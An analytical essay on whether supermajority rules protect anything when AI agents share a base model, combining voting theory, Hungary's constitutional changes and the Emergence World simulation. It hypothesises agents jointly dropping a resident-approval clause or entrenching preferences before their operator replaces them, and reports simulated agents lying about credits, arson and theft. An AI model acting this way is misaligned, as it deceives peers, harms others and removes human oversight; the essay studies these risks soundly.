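# Supermajority votes by AI agents that share training and preferences

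## How a supermajority protects a rule, and what it assumes about the voters

Under a supermajority rule, a proposal passes only with more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes. Unanimity is the extreme case. Constitutions and courts use such rules where a change should be hard to make or a verdict hard to reach. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, give familiar examples: the United States Congress needs two thirds to override a president's veto, three quarters of the American states must agree to a constitutional amendment, and an English criminal jury that cannot reach unanimity needs at least ten votes to two. A provision is entrenched if changing it requires a harder procedure than the ordinary one. If a proposal to change it falls short, the existing rule stays, even when most voters want to remove it.

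Groups of AI agents could also require a supermajority to change their rules. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, ten agents might manage a housing cooperative's budget under a written charter that they can amend with seven votes. One clause requires them to get a resident's approval before spending more than a set sum. The residents can't vote on amendments, so the clause lasts only as long as at least four agents refuse to drop it.

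Each agent has its own role, instructions and memory, but it runs on a base model, which is a trained language model. All ten agents may run on the same base model, or on several that one developer trained in similar ways. A single quirk of training could then decide all ten votes, even though they are counted as separate judgments, and the seventh vote would be no harder to get than the first.

Ten agents can agree because they share an error or because they share a preference. When they share an error, they make the same mistake about a question that has a right answer. For example, all ten might misread the accounts and conclude that the approval clause has never prevented a loss. When they share a preference, they want the same outcome, whether or not any of them is mistaken. All ten might read the accounts correctly, see that the clause protects residents, and still prefer to spend without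 asking. The vote is ten to nil in both cases, but better information could correct only the shared error. The two classic arguments for high thresholds differ in the same way, since one concerns what voters want and the other concerns what they get wrong.

### Costs that a majority can impose

Buchanan and Tullock gave the argument from conflicting interests in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what issues will come up. That person weighs two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses they expect from decisions that other people take against their interest. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a loss they can veto. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching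 agreement. These rise as more people must agree, and climb steeply near unanimity, where the group needs every voter's consent and any voter can hold out for the whole gain. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

For everyday business, a person may prefer a voting threshold well short of unanimity. A single bad decision about basic rights or property could be ruinous, so for changes to these the person will accept a lot of bargaining in exchange for something close to a veto. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot and may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbouring owners. Entrenchment follows the same logic by making a charter harder to change than a budget.

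A supermajority requirement protects a rule by letting a minority of voters block changes to it by voting no. Goodin and List show that if a proposal needs a margin of m votes among n voters, any group larger than (n − m)/2 can block it. The cooperative requires seven votes to three, a margin of four, so any four agents hold a veto. This protects the rule only if four agents want to use that veto.

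Buchanan and Tullock explicitly assumed that nobody can identify in advance who will make up the winning side, and that there is no clear basis for permanent coalitions. They conceded that the theory has little relevance to a society that splits into predictable blocs, one of which has a clear advantage when the members write the rules. Suppose seven of the cooperative's agents run on one base model and three on another, and the two groups have different preferences. The seven are then such a bloc. They reach the threshold every time without the other three, who end up worse off.

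If ten agents run on a single model and always want the same thing, none of them is ever on the losing side. External costs among the voters are then zero at any threshold, even a simple majority, so the agents have no reason of their own to want a supermajority rule. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, makes a similar point about human communities. A homogeneous population can work with a demanding rule because its members reach agreement easily, but it is more likely to accept a less demanding one because it has less to fear.

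*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) models electorates that can replace their own voting rule, with a focus on organisations that members govern by votes on a blockchain. A voter in the model prefers whichever rule gives it the better chance of getting its way in future decisions. If ten agents that always vote alike can vote on their own rule, they are indifferent between a threshold of seven and a threshold of six, because every rule that passes what all support and rejects what all oppose gives each agent its way every time. The higher threshold then survives if indifferent voters favour the status quo, but otherwise the first proposal to lower it can pass.

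A charter could set a separate, higher threshold for changing the voting rule, an arrangement that Barberà and Jackson analysed in 2004. But agents that vote alike would meet the higher threshold too. Gafni doubts the arrangement more generally, because whoever controls ordinary votes on budgets, appointments and emergencies can often make the higher threshold irrelevant without amending it.

The argument from costs requires voters whose interests conflict. Unlike the other argument, it doesn't require them to be statistically independent, so cohesive groups are no obstacle. Goodin and List recommend a special majority where a minority is cohesive and has strong, distinctive interests. Where any two voters are as likely to oppose each other as to side together, they note that simple majority rule gives every voter the best chance of being on the winning side. If four agents on one model voted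 as a block against six on another, a rule requiring more than six votes would let the four protect whatever they care about.

### Errors that a vote should catch

People sometimes vote to establish a fact, as when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a group may do this better than one person. If a question has two possible answers, and voters are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, then the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than any one member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84.4% of the time.

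A simple majority shows only that one answer is more likely than the other. Goodin and List derive the supermajority from a stricter standard of proof, like proof beyond "reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial. Suppose both answers start out equally likely and each voter is right with probability p. Each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides them by the same amount, so a yes majority of m votes gives odds of (p/(1 − p)) to the power m.

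Suppose each of the cooperative's agents has a 70% chance (p = 0.7) of being right about whether the charter would work better without the approval clause. The multiplier is then 7/3. A six-to-four vote makes yes about 84% likely to be correct, and a seven-to-three vote makes it about 97% likely. A group that wants to be 95% sure before it amends the charter should therefore require seven votes out of ten.

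The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, meaning that once the true answer is given, one agent's mistake carries no information about another's. If the ten agents are always right together and wrong together, the other nine votes add no information to the first. The formula gives a 99.98% probability that yes is correct after a unanimous yes vote, but the real probability is 70%, the same as after one agent's vote. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, states the general result that a perfectly correlated jury is exactly as reliable as a single juror.

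Competent voters agree partly because they are looking at the same facts, so agreement alone does not prove that their errors are dependent. The usual measure is the pairwise correlation, which runs from 0 for two unrelated votes to 1 for two that are always identical. Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes and no are correct equally often. The pairwise correlation between their votes is then 0.16, although the correlation between their errors is zero. Judging how strong a supermajority of agents is as evidence therefore requires examining their errors on questions with known answers.

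Condorcet's theorem can hold even when votes are partly correlated, and in 1992 Krishna Ladha worked out how much correlation it allows. In Kaniovski's summary, the theorem's conclusions survive if the average correlation stays below a limit, which falls as the group grows. Ladha's 1993 follow-up treats voters who draw on common information. Their votes are independent once that information is fixed, but positively correlated across cases. Copies of one model that read the same briefing would fit this description well. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the original theorem's independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

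Correlated voters still help, but less than their number suggests, and it is hard to tell how much less from a correlation. Kaniovski takes three jurors who are each right 75% of the time and gives their correct votes a pairwise correlation of 0.2. These figures determine how often any two jurors are right together, but not how often all three are. Three standard ways of filling in the missing probability give the majority a 78.8%, 80.4% or 84.4% chance of being right, and the last is the same as for independent jurors. Across all distributions that fit the jurors' accuracy and correlation, the majority's chance of being right ranges from 70% to 90%.

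The chance that all three jurors are wrong changes much more, from 1.6% if they are independent to 4.4%, 5.2% or 7.2% under the same three methods. This is the worrying change for an entrenched clause, because a unanimous mistake passes at any threshold.

### Ten voters and a correlation of one third

The same gap appears when we ask only how often a proposal passes, without assuming there is a right answer. Suppose each of ten voters has a 50% chance of approving a proposal, and it needs seven votes to pass, as in Emergence World, a simulated society of ten agents with a 70% rule.

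If ten voters decide independently and each is equally likely to approve or reject a proposal, their votes can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. Seven approvals occur in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and ten in 1. The proposal therefore gets at least seven votes in 176 cases, or 17.2% of the time, and all ten in one case, or 0.1%. If the voters always vote the same way, the proposal gets all ten votes half the time and none otherwise, so it passes half the time whatever the threshold.

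Now suppose the pairwise correlation is one third. For votes with a 50% approval rate, the correlation is (P − 1/4) / (1/4), where P is the chance that two given voters both approve. A correlation of one third therefore means that two given voters both approve one third of the time. At least two simple processes produce this correlation.

In one of them, a third of proposals contain something that every voter responds to identically, so a single random draw decides all ten votes. On the other two thirds, the voters decide independently. Any two voters both approve with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/3, as required. The chance of at least seven approvals is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 17.2%, or 28.1%, and the chance of all ten is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 0.1%, or 16.7%.

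The other process picks an approval rate for each proposal uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each voter then approves independently at that rate. The probability that two given voters both approve is the average of the squared rate, which is again 1/3. The distribution of votes can be found using eleven random numbers between 0 and 1. One is the approval rate, and each of the ten voters approves if its own number is lower. The rate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so every tally from zero to ten approvals has a 1/11 chance. A proposal therefore has a 4/11 chance (36.4%) of getting at least seven approvals and a 1/11 chance (9.1%) of getting all ten.

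| How the ten votes arise | Pairwise correlation | Seven or more approve | All ten approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| One shared draw a third of the time | 1/3 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| Approval rate drawn between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Identically | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The middle rows have the same individual approval rate and the same correlation, but the varying approval rate is more dangerous at seven votes, while the shared draw is almost twice as dangerous at unanimity. The protection a threshold gives therefore depends on the form of the dependence as well as its size, and the cooperative could not judge that protection from an audit that reported only a pairwise correlation.

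The table also shows that raising the threshold helps much less when votes are correlated. Going from seven votes to ten makes passage 176 times rarer among independent voters, but only four times rarer with a varying approval rate and less than twice as rare with a shared draw. A simple majority would hide this difference. With eleven voters, six votes would carry a proposal exactly half the time under all four processes, because approval and rejection are symmetric. Correlation of this kind weakens the high thresholds, which people choose for the rules they most want to keep.

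Adding voters makes unanimous approval much rarer when their approval rate varies, but hardly changes it when they share a draw. Among 100 voters with a varying approval rate, only one in 101 proposals gets unanimous approval. With a shared draw, 16.7% do, and the figure would be the same with a million voters. Under a rule requiring 70 votes out of 100, independent voters would pass about 0.004% of proposals, compared with 16.7% for voters with a shared draw and 30.7% for voters with a varying approval rate.

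Either process could describe agents that share a base model. If training has given the model a fixed response to certain subjects, the shared draw describes the agents' votes on those subjects. If the model only leans one way on each proposal, and randomness in how it generates text decides the individual votes, the varying rate describes them better. A developer could probably tell the two apart by putting the same proposals to the agents many times and counting how often all ten vote the same way.

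### Is agreement among similar voters still consent?

There is a serious objection to treating any of this as a defect. If all ten agents approve an amendment, all ten have consented to it, and it does not matter why they think alike. Siblings' votes all count, even if they grew up in the same house. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter in which Buchanan and Tullock defend their extreme case, supports this objection. They argue that unanimity makes collective action voluntary in one sense, because it goes ahead only if every member accepts it, if necessary in return for compensation. Their argument does not require members to have formed their preferences separately.

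A rule that discounted similar votes by checking which model cast them would also violate anonymity, which Goodin and List count among the conditions that make a voting rule democratic. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters choose each option, not on which voters do. Ordinary supermajority rules meet this condition.

The objection has little force against shared error. People can sincerely consent to something because of a false belief, and their sincerity does not make the belief true. If the purpose of requiring seven votes was to be 95% sure, ten votes that share a flaw do not meet that standard, even if each vote is genuine.

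Shared preferences are a harder problem, and the answer has to come from outside the electorate. Consent binds only those who give it, and the cooperative's residents, whose money is at stake, gave none. Unanimity eliminates external costs only for the people who hold a veto. Buchanan and Tullock's theory can account for those left out. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they argue that a political unit should grow as long as the costs that spill over between it and outsiders exceed the added cost of including those outsiders in decisions. In their example, a family's choices about schooling affect the street, the town and, slightly, the whole country. By that test, the residents should have a vote on the approval clause or, failing that, something that serves the same purpose.

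In human assemblies, voters often disagree enough for a supermajority rule to protect people who can't vote. An entrenched clause protects children, foreigners and later generations partly because some voters have children, foreign spouses or a concern for the future, and a high threshold lets a fairly small number of these voters block a change. Agents that share the same preferences lack this disagreement, so a high threshold doesn't protect outsiders in this way.

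This reply is a good argument for protecting the residents but a weaker one for diversity among the agents. Ten agents running on ten unrelated models could still vote to drop the approval clause if all ten preferred to spend without asking.

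## Hungary, 2010 to 2013: one party holds two thirds of the seats

Human assemblies can also lose the disagreement that makes a high threshold protective. In April 2010 an alliance of two Hungarian parties, Fidesz and the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. Amending the constitution took 258 votes, two thirds of all members. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, point out that an amendment needed no further approval, because Hungary had no second chamber and did not require a referendum or a later parliament to confirm the change.

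The opposition held 123 seats, six short of the 129 it needed to block a change. The protection therefore depended on whether at least six members of the alliance would ever withhold their votes.

### How 53% of the votes became 68% of the seats

The alliance won its 68% of the seats with 53% of the votes. Hungary filled 176 seats in single-member districts and the other 210 from county and compensatory lists. Each district elected one member, so a party with a moderate lead across the country could win almost all the districts. A party that won all 176 would need only 82 of the 210 list seats, or 39%, to reach the 258 needed for two thirds of parliament.

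If seats had been allocated in proportion to votes, the alliance would have had about 205 and would have needed 53 more deputies to pass any amendment. Other parties won 47% of the vote, well over a third, but too few seats to block an amendment. The two-thirds threshold applied to seats, and the electoral system had already removed much of the disagreement among voters before any deputy voted.

### What the alliance did with its majority

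Kovács and Tóth count ten changes to the constitution within half a year. Several weakened the Constitutional Court, which was the main check on parliament. Previously, a committee with one member from each parliamentary group had nominated the judges, so the parties had to agree. The alliance gave the parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats, which let it nominate judges alone.

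When parliament imposed a 98% tax on public-sector severance pay and backdated it to the start of the year, the court still struck it down unanimously. The alliance responded by amending the constitution to allow such taxes to reach back five years. It also barred the court from reviewing budget and tax laws except on a short list of grounds, such as the right to life and freedom of religion. The list left out the grounds on which the court had usually annulled such laws, including property rights.

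An earlier coalition, which also held two thirds of the seats between 1994 and 1998, showed some willingness to write a new constitution together with the opposition. It added a clause requiring four fifths of parliament's members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. In 2010 that meant 309 votes, 46 more than the alliance had. But the clause did not require four fifths for its own repeal, and on 5 July 2010 parliament removed it by a two-thirds vote.

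Andrew Arato, a critic of the repeal whom Kovács and Tóth cite, argued that two thirds cannot change what only four fifths can change. That is a sensible reading of the clause's purpose, because the clause could not restrain a two-thirds majority that was free to delete it. But the text required four fifths for only one kind of resolution, and two thirds could repeal the clause itself under the ordinary amendment rule. A higher threshold protects a clause only if repealing the threshold takes as many votes. If the housing cooperative's charter required nine votes to drop the residents' approval clause, but seven votes could delete the nine-vote requirement, seven votes would be enough to remove the approval clause.

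If repealing the four-fifths rule had itself required a four-fifths vote, the alliance in Hungary could not have repealed it alone, because it had only 68% of the seats. The same requirement would not protect the rule among agents that always vote alike, since any vote to repeal it would be unanimous.

The alliance's deputies introduced a draft constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 14 March 2011. Parliament debated it for nine days and adopted it on 18 April by 262 votes to 44, with one abstention, according to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011). The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote. Salzmann (2011), in *Hungarian parliament passes authoritarian constitution*, a hostile account on a socialist website, gives the same count and attributes all 262 votes to the alliance. The alliance had won 263 seats a year earlier, so its deputies voted almost as a single bloc.

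The alliance also used the two-thirds rule in the new constitution to protect its choices. The text referred more than 50 times to "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. These laws covered ordinary policy such as taxes, pensions and family support. In its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted high thresholds for matters such as fundamental rights. But it warned that extending them so far would let a two-thirds majority cement its preferences and make later elections less significant. A bloc that meets a threshold today can use it to constrain later majorities that fall short of it. Agents that share a preference could do the same by writing that preference into a charter just before their operator replaces some of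 them.

In 2013 the Fourth Amendment barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, though the court could still check whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. From then on, as the jurist Péter Hack explains in Infostart's *Ezért nem semmisíthette meg az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026), no national body could limit what a two-thirds majority wrote into the constitution, although European courts might still rule against it.

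### The claim of a mandate

The alliance argued in its defence that voters had asked for this. Soon after the election, parliament issued a proclamation calling the result a "revolution in the polling booth" and the birth of a new social contract. The defence is a serious one, because the alliance won under electoral rules it had not written and amended the constitution by the procedure the constitution laid down. In a related argument for the 2013 restriction on the court, Hack says that if judges could overrule the content of an amendment, they would take over a power that belongs to elected deputies.

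Critics replied that winning an election is different from winning agreement on a constitution. Voters in April 2010 had no draft to judge, because none appeared until the following March. The government sent every citizen a questionnaire on twelve issues, and by an unaudited count, about 900,000 people returned it. But officials were still processing the answers when the draft reached parliament. The Venice Commission regretted the lack of consensus on both the process and the content, and found that the majority and the opposition had held no genuine dialogue. It later called the frequent amendments a sign of an "instrumental" attitude to the constitution, as S.C. Services (2013) acknowledges in a brief answering such criticism.

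The mandate gave the alliance a good claim to govern, and its amendments were lawful under the ordinary amendment rule. But the mandate did less to satisfy the purpose of the two-thirds requirement, which Kovács and Tóth trace to a pact made during the transition from communism. Under that pact, a governing majority was not supposed to reshape the constitution alone. The alliance won 53% of the votes and met the requirement without the wider agreement that the requirement was meant to secure.

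### A new two-thirds majority in 2026

Fidesz governed with two thirds of the seats for 14 years in all. Control of the constitution then passed to Péter Magyar's Tisza party at the April 2026 election. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the now smaller parliament, eight more than it needed for two thirds, as Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports.

Tisza soon used its two-thirds majority. In June parliament set a retroactive eight-year limit on serving as prime minister, which in practice bars the Fidesz leader Viktor Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). The Seventeenth Amendment, passed in July, removed President Tamás Sulyok, limited deputies to 12 years in parliament and restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, according to iDNES.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili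 dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*.

Fidesz and KDNP challenged the amendment, which was aimed at Fidesz, in the Constitutional Court. Their own earlier majority had elected most of the court's judges. On 17 August the court rejected the challenge because a restriction that Fidesz had written in 2013 allowed it to review only procedure.

Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* reports that Human Rights Watch compared Tisza's amendment to the measures of the Fidesz years. It also reports that András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whose term ended early under Fidesz, defended the amendment by arguing that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state. Baka soon had a personal stake in the matter, because parliament elected him to succeed Sulyok on 11 August, according to VietnamPlus' *Tòa án Hiến pháp Hungary bác kiến nghị sửa đổi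 luật*. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Venice Commission put Sulyok's removal on the agenda for its session of 11 and 12 December.

Tisza's legal spokesman promised a more proportional electoral law within two years, so that no single party could easily win two thirds of the seats again. The law would leave the two-thirds threshold unchanged.

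The party also plans a new constitution. On 4 December 2026 Magyar announced a public consultation on a draft law for preparing it, according to Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026). A 40-member body would comment on the text. The governing party would name ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, other parties four, and civic, legal and academic organisations the rest. The body could only advise, though the government would have to give detailed reasons for ignoring a proposal. The draft law sets no deadline.

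The referendum planned after parliament's vote would be a stronger check. Under current rules, a referendum is valid only if at least half of all eligible voters cast valid votes. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), from a newspaper critical of Tisza, calculates that this requires just over 4 million voters, while Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April. Opposition supporters could therefore defeat the constitution by staying at home, even though their deputies cannot block it. But the turnout rule has the same weakness as the four-fifths clause, because Tisza has enough seats to change it before the referendum.

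### When nobody votes as a bloc

Breaking up the blocs carries the opposite danger. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) simulates a parliament of 1,000 members with a larger party, a smaller party and independents chosen by lot. Party members always support proposals from their own side and judge all others by a common party standard. Each independent has a personal standard and votes yes only if a proposal offers enough benefit both to society and to that member.

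On average, a quarter of the independents support a typical proposal. In the model's equations, a two-thirds rule requires 668 votes. The two parties can supply those votes together if there are at most 332 independents, or with the usual quarter of independents if there are at most 443. With more than 443, a typical proposal fails even when both parties support it. In simulations where the larger party had 55% of the party members, the share of proposals that passed fell sharply above this threshold, a condition that Millar-Sáez and colleagues call "structural paralysis".

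Under the model's voting rules, almost no proposal could get 668 votes in a chamber made up entirely of independents. The model draws each member's personal benefit at random, so the benefit meets that member's standard only half the time. Even a proposal with the greatest possible benefit to society would get about 500 votes, and a typical one about 250.

Some of this paralysis comes from the model's design, because its members cannot bargain, rewrite a proposal or trade votes. Real assemblies often build large majorities in these ways. Still, Hungary had a mild version of this paralysis in the 1990s, when talks on a new constitution collapsed because the parties' ideas were too far apart. The existing constitution kept its basic structure until 2010.

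Making voters more independent protects bad rules as well as good ones, because deadlock also blocks needed changes. Suppose the cooperative's approval clause sets a spending limit of 50 euros, and prices then triple. Ten agents with unrelated standards might all think the old limit absurd and still fail to find seven votes for any new one.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks

A party bloc is visible, and its leaders have to work constantly to hold it together. Deputies sit under a party label, so the opposition knew in 2010 which 263 votes to worry about. Party leaders can deny a rebel promotion or a place on the next list of candidates, and they need these sanctions because members may privately disagree. Opponents of an amendment can try to persuade those members. Agents that agree because of shared training need no leader to keep them in line, and there may be no six among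 them reluctant enough to block an amendment by defecting. Their different names and roles can also hide the bloc until a vote or a test reveals it.

Hungarian voters could remove Fidesz's majority, although it took them until 2026, whereas the cooperative's agents face no election. The nearest equivalent would be their operator replacing the base model, which could change all ten votes at once without making them any less alike. The residents would have no say in choosing the new model and no assurance that it would give more weight to their approval clause than the old one did.

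## Emergence World: ten agents on one model vote under a 70% rule

Ten agents on one base model have already governed themselves under a rule much like the housing cooperative's, but only in a simulated town. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town, which they call worlds, for 15 days with ten agents in each. Each of four worlds used a single model for all its agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

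The worlds otherwise started out alike. Each had the same ten characters, with roles such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and resource strategist, and the same 120-plus software tools. The tools let agents talk, trade, publish and vote, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings, which the rules forbade. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by persuading their peers that they had achieved something. The agents therefore had something to compete for, as Buchanan and Tullock's argument for high thresholds requires.

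### How the agents could change their rules

Any agent could submit a proposal at the town hall. An administrator, a language-model agent outside the ten, checked it for clarity and duplication and carried it out if it passed the vote. A successful proposal could amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add a tool, create a new agent or delete an existing one. Some of these changes were irreversible. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about its study, reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

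Akkil and colleagues describe the platform as requiring 70% approval among the agents present at the town hall, but the constitution they gave the agents requires 70% of all agents. The constitution also counts the proposer as a yes automatically and rejects a proposal once it can no longer reach the threshold. An extract from the Claude world's log fits the constitution, because each proposal in it passed with six votes besides the proposer's, making seven of the ten agents.

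With ten living agents, seven yes votes passed a proposal and four no votes blocked it. Voting could stop at that point, so up to three agents might never vote on a proposal that passed. Not voting had the same effect as voting no, because the threshold was 70% of all living agents.

Lowering the 70% threshold would also have taken seven votes, a safeguard that Hungary's four-fifths clause lacked. But changing an article of the constitution took no more votes than any other decision, such as a grant of credits.

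### The votes in each world

In the Claude world, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". Within the first simulated day, the agents ratified twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable. By the end, they had added 32 articles to a constitution that began with five.

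| World | Share of votes in favour | New articles | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 98% | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | Between 55% and 85% | 12 | 10 | 683 |
| Grok | "High", or between 55% and 85% | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes cast | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | Near 55%, or between 55% and 85% | 15 | 3 | 352 |

The crime totals and the second descriptions of the Grok and mixed votes come from Emergence AI. The rest comes from Akkil and colleagues, who regard 55% to 85% as a healthy range, with gridlock below it and rubber-stamping above. They chose these limits themselves, and the limits apply to individual votes, not to the share of proposals that passed.

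Press coverage has confused the share of votes in favor with the share of proposals passed. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports "332 votes cast in favor of 58 proposals", but 332 was the total, and about seven of those votes were against. A reader could easily conclude that 98% of the proposals passed, which is impossible under the constitution's rule. Passing 57 of the 58 would have taken 342 yes votes besides the proposers' own, more than all the votes cast. The roughly 325 yes votes could have passed at most 54 proposals.

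So at least four proposals did not pass. Blocking a proposal took four votes against it, and the handful of votes cast against proposals could have blocked at most two. The others must have stalled because too few agents voted, or dropped out in some other way.

In the mixed world, a share of yes votes near 55% could mean that the agents rejected well over 45% of proposals. Suppose all ten agents are alive, the proposer is in favour, and each of the other nine independently votes yes with a probability of 55%. A proposal then gets the six further votes it needs only 36% of the time, so 64% fail. If the probability is instead 85%, the top of the "healthy" range, 97% of proposals pass, so a group can look deliberative by its share of yes votes and still adopt almost every proposal.

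These are illustrations, not estimates of what happened. The real rejection rate in the mixed world depended on how the "no" votes were spread across proposals and how many agents were still alive to vote. The agents there rejected some proposals but added 15 articles to the constitution.

### A shared model did not guarantee agreement

The Gemini world is the clearest evidence that agents on the same model don't necessarily vote alike. All ten agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, yet at least 15% of their votes were against. Since the rule counts every proposer as a yes, each vote against was a disagreement with another agent on the same model.

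The Grok world is weaker evidence because its agents voted on only a few proposals before they all died, about four days in, and the two accounts describe their approval rate differently. In the GPT-5-mini world, proposals were put to a vote but nobody voted, and all the agents died within seven days. When a rule counts not voting as a no, a shared habit of not voting blocks every change, good or bad. Agents sharing one model therefore passed nearly everything in one world, split in another and decided nothing in a third. In GovSim-SelfGovern, another simulated society, agents on one model also voted laws down.

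The agents in the Claude world voted almost unanimously even though their instructions discouraged it. Every agent's prompt included a direction to weigh each proposal's pros and cons and not to vote for everything. The constitution called for independent judgment, and the conflict mediator's role included challenging the others when they agreed too easily. With ten different roles and these instructions, the agents still cast only about seven no votes in 332, so the cooperative should not count on job titles and prompts to produce the four refusals its approval clause depends on.

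Other parts of the set-up favoured approval. Getting a proposal accepted raised an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain, and the constitution made voting a duty. Both applied in every world, so they alone can't explain why the Claude agents approved more than the Gemini agents did. But each world's agents voted on proposals they had written themselves, and the Claude agents may have written ones that were easier to accept.

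### What a 98% approval rate leaves open

Voters can approve nearly everything without their votes being correlated. If nine voters each approve a proposal independently with a probability of 98%, all nine approve it 83% of the time, and at least six almost always do. Independent voters would have produced much the same total as the Claude agents, but the pattern of no votes could differ. Seven no votes spread over seven proposals would suggest that agents objected individually, while four on a single proposal would suggest that they objected together. Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing the raw vote records, so others could check the pattern, although seven no votes are too few to settle much.

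The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so the records of a typical decision don't show how all ten would have voted. Agents that had not yet voted when a measure passed might have opposed it, and we therefore can't tell how many of these measures would have passed if nine or ten votes had been required.

A careful group of humans might well have supported the same testable research claims, so the agents' near-unanimous support doesn't show that the supermajority rule failed. Showing that would require proposals the agents should have blocked, and the study did not include a matched set of harmful proposals. The ten agents were also the whole population, so nobody was in the position of the cooperative's residents, and the votes can't show whether agents on one model would protect people who have no vote.

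The agents had conflicting interests. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world where an agent told a peer it had no credits left, and usually asked for some, while it still held credits. Yet these agents voted together on almost everything. Their conflicts over credits make it less likely that they agreed just because they had nothing to disagree about, but don't explain why they agreed.

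One possible reason is that the agents had settled matters before voting. Agents could comment on a proposal, its author could revise it, and the resource strategist had instructions to lobby others face to face before a vote. The vote tally therefore partly reflects how well those discussions went. Human legislatures also pass many measures almost unanimously after bargaining.

*Project Sid* (2024), an earlier simulation by Altera, shows how strong this influence can be. It placed 25 voting agents in the video game Minecraft under a constitution that taxed about 20% of their possessions. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxation. A separate agent turned the voters' feedback into amendments, put these to a vote and updated the constitution. The voters' feedback and ballots moved towards whichever side was campaigning. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the legal rate fell from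 20% to between 5% and 10%, and the tax agents actually paid fell from 20% to 9%.

Three campaigners were thus able to move an electorate of 25 in either direction, which a fixed preference from training would not explain. Susceptibility to the same arguments is a separate danger for a supermajority rule. If copies of one model all respond to an argument in the same way, an argument that persuades one of them may also win the other six votes needed to reach 70%.

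### More dissent in the mixed world, and more deaths

The mixed world's results don't clearly support a varied electorate. Its agents cast the most votes of all five worlds and disagreed a great deal, but seven of the ten died and crime was common. The exact number of crimes is uncertain, because the company's web page lists 352 while the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. In that breakdown, two agents on Gemini committed 216 of the crimes.

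One of the two, Flora, burned down the home of another agent, Kade, and twice burned the library. Agents have reason to vote against an arsonist whatever model they run on, so the dissent may reflect the violence as much as the variety of models. The deaths also meant that once three agents were left, a 70% threshold among the living required unanimity, because two out of three is only 67%.

Mixing the models also changed how each one behaved. Crimes and intimidation made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04%. After the fires, Kade, which ran on Claude, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. If voting shifts in the same way, we can't predict a mixed electorate's decisions by adding up how each model votes among its own copies. Agents from different developers might dissent more when they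 are together, or they might drift towards a common position.

All these comparisons rest on one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same broad outcomes, but the specific numbers varied. They used the developers' cheaper models and present the findings as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. This evidence doesn't show that Claude agents in general approve 98% of what they vote on, or that mixing models causes agents to dissent or die.

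### An experiment that could settle it

The code repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists how mixed societies compare with "monocultures" as an open research question and announces a second season with newer models. Even with newer models, that season would not isolate the effect of the voting threshold if the agents again wrote their own proposals. A decisive experiment would have uniform and mixed electorates vote on the same damaging amendment at several thresholds.

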